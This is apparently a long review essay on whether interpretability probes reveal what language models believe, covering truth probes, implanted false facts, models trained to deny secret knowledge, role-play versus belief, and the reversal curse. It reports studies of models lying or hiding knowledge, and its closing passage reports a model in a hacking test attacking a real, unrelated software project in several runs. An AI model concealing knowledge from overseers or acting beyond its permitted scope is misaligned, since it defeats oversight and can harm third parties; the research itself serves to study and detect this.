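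Accuracy means that what we read from the representation is mostly true on questions where we expect the model to be right. If the model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs so well. But we can test accuracy only on settled facts, which also share other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners and being easy to check online. A probe that detected either property instead of truth would score well. So would a probe that did the important step itself, such as subtracting one date from another.

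Earlier work by the same two philosophers showed how easily this happens. They took probes that other researchers had trained on statements without negations. The probes had scored over 80% on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the philosophers added negated statements, even when the training data included some negations.

To be coherent, the readings must roughly obey logic and the laws of probability. They should stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, and should extend to compound sentences. We can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is even must also think there is a 50% chance that it is odd. Coherence is the easiest condition to meet without belief. The claims that are true in the Sherlock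 Holmes stories are about as coherent as those that are true in reality, and a model can keep track of them without believing that Holmes existed.

Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way, readable by the same method, for cities, arithmetic and every other subject. A direction that represents "an encyclopedia would say this" could meet this condition without being a belief. A model that keeps track of truth can also fail the condition if it does so differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the representation useful to us, and they expect that better tools may reveal uniformity where today's tools don't. A network could then come to meet the condition without changing, just as people became able to factor a stored RSA number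 that had stayed the same.

The remaining condition, use, requires the network to use the representation as it would use a belief. This condition is the hardest to meet by accident, because a probe's own calculations have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test for use by intervening on the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false while shifting its activations from the "true" side of a candidate direction to the "false" side, or the reverse. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was probably using that direction.

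I don't think this version of the test is enough, because a direction that meant "the next word will be 'True'" would also pass. A better test would use a task in which the fact matters only indirectly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and has found similar record players for $50 and $75. We shift the model's activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood and see whether it now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one. They concede that nobody has a comprehensive set of such tests. A deceptive model and an honest one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things, so we would need to know much more about what a model is trying to do.

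The evidence so far on what models use weighs against a single central record of truth. When Ying and colleagues shifted activations along directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Shifting them along the general direction made the model slightly worse on this measure. The model may therefore not use the direction that best meets the uniformity condition.

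### Whose belief a probe finds

Even a direction that met all four conditions could record the beliefs of somebody other than the model. A network can predict text from the internet better if it keeps track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own, so more consistency tests won't distinguish them. Burns had suggested elsewhere that there would be few such features and that we could check each one to find the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

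The Alice experiments may be a case of this, since the probes' output corresponded to a character's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether the probes were tracking Alice's beliefs. When her opinion appeared in the prompt, the probes might have been detecting only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, which would not be anyone's belief.

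A probe might also detect what the user expects. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. Since the user expects falsehoods in this setup, they counted the true statements as lies. With that labelling, a probe should score near 0 if it detects truth and near 1 if it detects what the user expects. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored close to 0.5, so they weren't consistently measuring either.

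Showing that a model uses a representation doesn't establish that the representation is the model's own belief if its task is to predict or please people, because such a model also needs to represent what people would say. The human simulator in the SmartVault example raises this problem. In the supply contract example, a probe might classify the renewal clause as fair because the model judges it fair, because a supplier's lawyer would, or because the client probably will. To tell these apart, we need cases in which the answers differ and we already know which is the model's own. According to Farquhar and colleagues, establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know, "is not currently a well-defined procedure".

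### Models with planted knowledge

One way around this is to build models whose knowledge the researchers have chosen. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

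Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions, where an overseer could check the answers, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that followed the model's output would reproduce Bob's mistakes. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 at identifying the truth, where 0.5 is chance, and one trained with correct answers on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

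Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, although its supposed advantage was that it could learn from unlabelled hard questions. The choice of layer again mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer regardless of the model's output, while those on later layers sometimes followed that output.

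In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers didn't simply switch to following the output when the name changed to Alice. This suggests that the network carries some record of both answers, whichever name is in the input. We call Alice's answer the model's knowledge largely because it is correct.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as one to reply in Polish, without revealing what it says. A third answers as if the user were a woman, or a man in another version, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

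Before trying to extract the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used them. For example, they asked the third model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret, while ordinary models without it scored at or slightly above chance.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. When the auditor had only a direct question and the model's reply to work from, the methods that helped most used text alone, such as writing the first few words of the model's reply for it. These raised the success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the activations also helped in both cases, but less. Almost no method worked for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed.

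Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from activations by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret appeared in the activations in only some runs. By Christiano's definition, the model knows the user's gender because its answers depend on it. But when the model denies knowing the gender, its activations may not contain that information for a probe to detect.

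### How deeply models believe implanted facts

The most thorough tests concern false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 of them, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They stated the fact in the prompt, edited the network's weights, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted.

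The researchers first tested whether a model applied a fact it had learned when the fact was only indirectly relevant. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven. Then they challenged the model, for instance by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

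Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of probe. They trained a standard truth probe on ordinary true and false statements. They trained an adversarial probe to find a direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, including implanted truths, and tested it on facts left out of its training. Direct editing of the weights did poorly throughout. The table gives the general pattern for the other two methods.

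| Implanted fact | Used in related tasks | Withstands challenge | Standard truth probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually reads it as true | Detects it as false |
| Plausible event, from documents | Yes | Yes | Reads it as true | Misses most cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood, from documents | Yes | Mostly | Reads it as true | Detects it as false |
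| Obvious falsehood, from documents | Sometimes | Sometimes | Less often reads it as true | Detects it as false |

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than only stating the facts there, but the models still abandoned them more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a particular fact did.

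### Whether the tests agree

If several independent methods give the same answer, they are probably measuring something definite. We trust that temperature is definite partly because mercury, gas and electrical thermometers agree. But agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a mistake. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, contrast-consistent search often agreed with a simpler method that ignores logical consistency, and both could detect whether a prompt contained the word "banana" or "shed" instead of whether a statement was true.

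The plausible events that Slocum and colleagues taught a model through documents do well by this standard. The model acted on them and defended them, and for most of them, neither kind of probe could distinguish them from the model's ordinary knowledge. These tests are different enough that their agreement counts against the claim that there is never a fact about what a network believes.

The tests disagree about claims stated in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" these claims are false, but the results would look much the same if the model accepted them for the purposes of a conversation and dropped them when challenged. The two probes don't strictly contradict each other, because implanted falsehoods can resemble truths more than they resemble ordinary falsehoods and still differ from truths in some way that a specially trained probe can detect. The study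 also used a 70-billion-parameter model for one probe and an 8-billion-parameter model for the other.

They warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. Their adversarial probe partly responded to how normal a statement seemed, perhaps because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

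Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that planted facts would provide known answers about what a model believes, but they came to doubt this. Researchers choose the documents that the model is trained on, but they can find out whether it came to believe them only by using the same tests that they would use on any other model. Smith and colleagues cite the mixed results of Slocum and colleagues as an illustration. Because researchers need the tests to judge whether the planting worked, they can't use the planted belief as an independent check on the tests.

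A similar doubt applies to Bob. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger. They note that the model might know these answers are wrong, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Mallen and colleagues controlled which answer was true and which one the model gave, but that alone doesn't determine which one it believed.

This objection applies less to the gender model, because the evidence that it knows the fact comes from how it uses the fact. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, though they think role-play could still complicate it. An overseer who read only the model's denial would miss information that shaped its other answers, whether or not we call that information a belief.

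## Beliefs that change with the conversation or the role

Sokol and colleagues argued models into accepting that the Earth is flat, but they could see only what the models wrote. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied truth probes to a model's internal representations during conversations in which it came to make strange claims. The probe's readings changed along with what the model wrote.

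### A factuality direction that reverses

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Lampinen and colleagues collected yes-or-no questions on basic science and on what kind of system the model is, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". One question was whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They showed the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. This let them see how the model represented answers it would never give on its own. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and tested it on the rest.

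To summarise how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, they defined a margin. Write φ(q, a) for the probe's score when answer a follows question q, with higher scores for answers that look more factual. If a⁺ is the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe now tends to read wrong answers as the factual ones.

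They started with a children's game in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Playing along, the model replies that it isn't opposite day and that it won't do so. In the two examples that follow, it places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and says the Earth is larger than the sun. After this short exchange, the margin on new science questions had become negative, and a direction they had fitted to ethical questions had also reversed.

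The obvious explanation is that the probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one, rather than factuality itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction, adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data with the true answers still labelled as factual. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify all of these added examples, so the new probe had to rely on a different signal. The researchers used this stricter probe for their main experiments.

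They then ran it on two longer conversations written by other models or people, replaying the text as though Gemma had taken part. One, from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), discusses the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, they tested the general questions again, along with new ones on its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

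The margin for the general questions stayed roughly the same. The margin for questions on the topic became negative in both conversations, even with the stricter probe. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern, and the table gives the percentage that were right.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
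| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The results on consciousness depend on which answers we count as factual, and some philosophers would dispute the choice. The chakra questions don't have this problem, and the change was larger for them.

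Lampinen and colleagues also had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation instead of replaying a script, keeping the user's side as close as possible to the original. The margin reversed in much the same way. It also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, though less strongly, and hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even with no earlier text, so there was no margin to reverse.

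Openly fictional text had much less effect. The readings barely changed after a user asked for a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma that became conscious, but still much less than after the conversations.

### What the reversal could mean

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung depending on which side was speaking. In another test, they ended the chakra conversation with an added exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticises them. This reversed much of the drop in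 the margin but didn't bring it above zero.

They also note that the effect is similar whether Gemma takes part in a conversation or is shown a replay of one, which they consider consistent with role-play. This is weak evidence for role-play, because Gemma receives its own earlier words as text in either case. If it formed its beliefs partly by relying on what it appeared to have said earlier, a forged transcript would change them as easily as a real one.

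The swings in the argument are harder to explain as changes of belief if there is only one believer, but we would expect them if the probe detected what the current speaker holds true. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data rules out a direction that means "the answer expected of me", but not one that means "true according to whoever is talking". On opposite day the speaker still knows the real answers and gives wrong ones as a game, whereas the spiritual teacher in the chakra conversation appears to mean what it says.

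The experiment also doesn't show that every record of the facts reversed, because Lampinen and colleagues followed only the directions that their own training questions picked out. A probe trained on examples from many such conversations, labelled with the true answers, might find another direction that stays the same throughout. Until someone looks for one, we can conclude only that a carefully fitted truth probe can give opposite readings for the same sentence at different points in a conversation.

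The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did worse. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified general facts well when no text came before them. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general facts.

The effect of an intervention can also reverse. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activations in a certain direction just before the model answers made it more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say no to the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a network use a representation for it to count as a belief, so a test of that requirement can also give different results in different contexts.

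### Gemini told that it is Qwen

Smith and colleagues met the same problem when they looked for clear examples of models lying. One source of examples is MASK, a benchmark meant to measure honesty. In one MASK scenario, the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President has heard of a possible breach and asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing its upright posture and steady voice before assuring him that everything was secure.

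MASK counts this answer as dishonest because it contradicts what the prompt says. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was guarding anything. They asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to come up in real use, and included prompts from real developers for comparison. All the models except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones.

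That question may be leading, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each prompt. It very often named a safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. A model might still not consider whether a scenario is realistic unless asked.

Smith and colleagues then told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They had hoped to produce a model that lied about its identity, but they came to think they had changed what it believed.

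To test this, Smith and colleagues told the models that they could stop role-playing and asked them to describe themselves. In the MASK scenarios, Gemini nearly always dropped the character and said that it was Gemini. But when a prompt had described it as Qwen, it kept saying that it was Qwen. The researchers could get it to identify as Gemini again only with long questioning and convincing evidence, or with contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's training).

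Smith and colleagues reject the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because a prompt that said "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and Gemini went back to its own identity when told to stop. Gemini didn't keep obviously fictional or implausible identities either, such as those of political figures. Persuasion also worked in only one direction, since the researchers couldn't easily talk Gemini into being Qwen when it had no system prompt.

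These comparisons show that the wording matters, but they don't rule out that the model was just following instructions. Asking a model to "pretend" sets up a game that the user can end. A prompt that only names the model Qwen can be read as a standing instruction about how to present itself to customers, and one prompt in the experiment explicitly told the model what to say if a user asked about its background. An employee whose manager has told her to answer the phone as "Sam" might also keep using the name when a caller says she can stop pretending.

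Identity is also an unusual subject for a test of belief, because a system prompt is often good evidence about which model is running, and the model has little other evidence besides its training. If the model has beliefs at all, it may be quite reasonable for it to accept what the prompt says about its identity, but it would be much less reasonable for it to accept that chakras have healing powers because of its own earlier remarks.

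### Changed belief, role-play or lying

Smith and colleagues see three possible descriptions of a model that, in character, asserts something it would normally deny. The character may have changed the model's beliefs. The model may be role-playing, with no intention of misleading anyone. Or it may be lying, meaning it still believes what it normally says and wants the listener to believe something else.

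Dung and Thormann (2026) warn that the term "role-play" covers many different positions, and they try to make the distinction between role-play and genuine agency testable.

The easiest test is to invite the model to stop pretending. A model that is role-playing can stop, whereas one whose belief has changed has no pretence to drop. But a lying model would also ignore the invitation if it still had a reason to lie. Gemini's insistence that it was Qwen is therefore evidence against casual role-play, but it doesn't show whether Gemini had changed its belief or was keeping up a deception.

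We can separate those two by changing what the model has to gain and what it thinks the listener already knows. Smith and colleagues use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets it outside. Similarly, if a model is lying when it says it is Gemini, its behavior should change when it is told that the user has seen the server logs, or that nobody minds which model is running.

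A wrong answer can be misleading on its own, as one case from Smith and colleagues shows. In an early version of another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told for a good reason. But it then told the user that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan, which would defeat the purpose of a lie. They suggest that the model was caught between refusing and following the instruction to reply with one letter, though they allow that it may have meant to deceive and been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

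We can also test for the belief with tasks that don't ask about it. Suppose the model that calls itself Qwen has to send a fault report to its developer. If it believes that it is Qwen, it should write to Alibaba. If it is playing a part but cares whether the report arrives, it should write to Google, its actual developer. Writing to Alibaba wouldn't prove the belief, however, because a sufficiently thorough role-player would do the same to stay in character.

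Suppose a Gemini model speaks, plans and bets as Qwen in every situation. Theories of belief differ on whether it believes it is Qwen. An interpretationist has no reason to deny that something there has that belief. Someone who identifies beliefs with internal representations could still ask whether the network also contains a record that it is Gemini, and whether anything depends on that record. If something does, the thorough role-player differs from the believer. If there is no such record, it is hard to say how the two would differ.

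The two Google DeepMind teams classify such cases differently. Smith and colleagues call Gemini's new identity a change of belief because it was hard to undo. Lampinen and colleagues call the chakra claims role-play, although a single exchange of self-criticism only partly reversed the change in the readings. But both teams found that open pretence had little lasting effect, while a prompt or conversation that wasn't presented as pretence had a large one.

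### Which entity holds the beliefs

Saying "the model believes it is Qwen" assumes we know what "the model" refers to. Google runs the same weights in a huge number of conversations at once, and in most of them the answer to "Which model are you?" would be Gemini. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. To solve it, we have to say which of the many processes in a language model belong to the same mind, if any do. They point out that the problem arises even for someone who regards talk of AI minds as a useful fiction.

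The trained weights are one candidate for the thing that has a model's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects it, partly because weights stay the same while a conversation develops, and partly because the same weights behave too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. Goldstein and Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behaviour well enough. They look for the entity whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary.

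The hardware is a worse candidate because a conversation may start on machines in New York and continue on others in Texas, and each machine handles many other conversations at the same time.

Chalmers (2025) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the quasi-beliefs we encounter when we talk to a chatbot belong to a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. On this view, if the company switches from a fast model to a slower reasoning model halfway through the conversation, we are still talking to the same entity because the thread continues.

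Beckmann and Butlin would count two entities in that case, because they favour the "virtual instance", meaning one model running on one conversation. Their argument rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it stores numbers that later steps can look up. In Llama 3 70B, the step at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. A different model can't use these numbers and has to process the transcript from the start.

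Beckmann and Butlin direct this argument mainly against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks successive steps have too little in common for any believer to persist from one to the next. Birch holds that only the transcript and the weights connect the steps, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations connect the steps far more richly than a transcript could. But activations add no Shannon information to the weights and the text, so the reply works only if it matters that the information is in a form the next step can readily use.

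The remaining candidates for the believer are personas. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give a model a broadly malicious character that appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin take this and similar findings as evidence that personas have a basis in the network's activations. They also suggest that the believer could be a persona within one conversation, or the persona that a given model takes on across many conversations. They think neither view is easy to dismiss.

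Murray Shanahan, a co-author of the study of Gemma, has defended a more deflationary view. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds recommend describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character "knows" or "thinks" something without ascribing to the language model human traits that it lacks. This makes it natural to say that the spiritual teacher believes in chakras, but it leaves open whether anything else in the system knows that this belief is false. Beckmann and Butlin report that Shanahan has since suggested that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context.

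*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three accounts of how a character's mental states relate to the model. According to realism, the model itself has them, and according to simulationism, it simulates them. The paper defends a version of the third account, fictionalism, on which the model generates personas much as an author creates characters. The choice matters to an overseer mainly when the character and the author would know different things. For example, a detective novelist knows who the murderer is from the first chapter, while the detective finds out in the last.

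### Measuring where beliefs differ

Philosophical argument may not settle which entity we should choose, but Smolin and Wilder show how to measure how much the choice matters.

When they had models reason several times about the same case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, about half of the variation in the reported probabilities came from differences between these lines of reasoning, or branches. They measured this share with the intraclass correlation:

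correlation = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches).

Suppose answers average 20% in one branch of reasoning and 40% in another. Each average is 10 points from the overall mean of 30%, so the variance between branches is 10² = 100. If answers within a branch also typically differ from its average by 10 points, the variance within branches is 100 too, and the correlation is 0.5.

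Smolin and Wilder also used the answers from one branch to predict the answers in another. These predictions were usually somewhat accurate, so runs that share weights tend to share beliefs. But evidence from the same branch generally gave better predictions, and sometimes much better ones. What a model appears to believe about a patient therefore depends partly on its weights and partly on the particular course of its reasoning.

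This experiment varied only the reasoning, but the same comparison would work for roles, and Gemma's answers in the table above give a rough idea of the result. Its answers in a fresh conversation predict its answers after the chakra conversation well on general facts but very poorly on chakras. It therefore does little harm to attribute the beliefs about general facts to the weights, but the beliefs about chakras, if they are beliefs, belong to something narrower than the weights. If answers from two unrelated conversations with a spiritual teacher predicted each other better than either set predicted answers from ordinary conversations, that would be evidence for a persona that exists across conversations.

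There may therefore be no single entity that holds all of a model's beliefs. This supports the objection that what a model knows depends on which entity we choose, but it also suggests that we can make that choice in a principled way. We can attribute each belief to the widest entity whose behaviour it still predicts.

### When the context is fixed

The parity standard concerns one output, which comes from one conversation. Overseers who apply it need to know what Gemma took to be true when it wrote a particular answer about chakras, not what it believes about them in general. They can rerun the conversation up to that point and examine every activation. In the supply contract case, it doesn't matter that the same model would defend the renewal clause in another conversation where it was playing the supplier's lawyer.

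Fixing the context in this way removes much of the variation, but differences between contexts still make a probe's readings hard to interpret, because its training examples come from other conversations. If the probe's direction can reverse between a fresh conversation and the end of a long one, a reading of "fair" at page 31 might mean "unfair". Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the question becomes part of the context. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking their test questions may have changed the role Gemma was playing.

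Accusations of lying depend even more on what the model says in other contexts. Suppose the bed maker's lawyer opens a new conversation, pastes in the two pages and asks whether the terms are bad for the buyer. The model says at once that they are. This shows that it used the words "standard renewal clause" to hide what it knew only if it already believed in the first conversation what it said in the second. Smith and colleagues point out that many tests of deception assume this. The assumption is safe for facts like the speed of sound, but it is least safe where a prompt has given the model a role, which is how researchers usually get models to deceive.

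An overseer could avoid these comparisons by counting only what the model believed in the conversation at hand, but this would make the standard too easy to meet. After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong, although with the same weights it answers most of them correctly in a fresh conversation. Judged only by its beliefs in that conversation, Gemma made honest mistakes, which Google DeepMind's plan leaves to ordinary safety engineering. But if information stored in the weights also counts as knowledge, Gemma had the right answers and gave wrong ones, which looks more like misalignment. Shah and colleagues' expansive notion of knowledge supports this second interpretation, because it includes all the information in the system.

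The choice also affects debate, their preferred method of oversight, because debate assigns roles to copies of the same model. In the scripted argument about consciousness, the factuality readings changed to match whichever side was speaking. If the same happens in debates, a probe would indicate that each debater believed its own case, so the judge couldn't use it to tell which one was arguing against what it knew.

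## Knowledge that appears under one question and not under another

A model can give inconsistent answers even when its role stays the same. It may supply a fact in reply to one question but fail to supply it when another question needs it. Anyone listing what the model knows has to decide whether to include that fact.

Strong models can be quite consistent. When Smolin and Wilder asked them for the same judgement in 16 forms, a single number predicted most of the responses. The failures in this section tend to appear when the model is asked about a fact from an unfamiliar direction, or has to act on the fact instead of stating it.

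### Facts that come out in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model learns in training that A is B but can't answer when asked about B. In a well-known example, which *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats, a model trained to answer "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when asked for Tom Cruise's mother often can't name Pfeiffer's son.

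*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments to trace such a model's failures mainly to the order in which the training text presents the facts. Models that had seen facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions. These results count against the explanation that the model doesn't understand how "mother" and "son" are related.

Researchers can reduce the problem by changing how they train a model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such a fix does inside a network. They taught Google's Gemma 3 4B invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington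 directed "A Journey through Time", and hid some of the words for the model to fill in. It then answered 45% of the reversed questions, up from almost none with ordinary training. When they never hid the person's name during training, the score fell to 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of a regular relationship between a model's activations for a fact and for its reverse, which we would expect if the model kept one record that could be retrieved from either end. A linear probe couldn't distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. The network seems to have stored two separate entries, although a linear probe would have missed a more complicated link between them. The single fact that Barrington directed the film may therefore be stored as two facts in the network, which can have either without the other.

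*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) is the largest recent study of recall. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight responses to each question. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question that replaces it. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed.

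GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

Part of the gap may come from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. The results on reversed questions are better evidence that models have trouble accessing facts they encode. Models did worse on these than on direct questions, but no worse when they could choose from a list of answers.

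Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Moore and colleagues in which models answered reworded or translated questions fairly consistently on simple factual topics, and less consistently on controversial ones. A model might still have learned a village mayor's name from a Portuguese newspaper and be unable to give it in English. On controversial topics, a model's answers may differ between languages because the texts it learned from differ, in which case the model hasn't failed to retrieve a fact.

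Written reasoning can also produce a fact that the model hasn't encoded, by combining others that it has, so Calderon and colleagues didn't allow reasoning in their encoding tests. They found some facts that a model couldn't supply from the passage but could supply after reasoning, though these were uncommon and some may have been good guesses. In the supply contract, a model might not connect the two dates if it has to answer yes or no at once, but might do so easily if it writes both down first.

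### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge relative to a way of scoring possible answers. For a given question, they collect right and wrong answers, pair each right one with each wrong one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The score can be the probability that the model outputs the answer, or the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear probe on the activations.

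One of the researchers' questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same name, B58. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B had a 76% chance of writing "BMW" and about a 1% chance of writing "Volvo", and ranking the answers by these probabilities put the right answer first in three of the eight pairs. When the researchers asked the model about each answer in turn, it got five pairs right, while the probe got all eight right.

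The example also includes answers that the model generated and then rated as unlikely to be correct. "Stellantis" came up when the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, but the model gave it almost no probability of being correct. It gave "BMW engines" about 25%. But it still gave "BMW" 94%, so checking didn't catch the main mistake.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best score that didn't use the activations (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

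The probe was trained on other questions, so it can't have learned who makes the B58 and must have relied on something in Gemma's activations. But in those 9% of cases the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list themselves, which an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't do. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among those the models produced raised their accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, whereas it would have reached 32% with the missing answers added. So an overseer's access to this knowledge depends partly on whether she can think of the right question.

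### A model that attacked a target it called real

Failing to name a bus manufacturer does little harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

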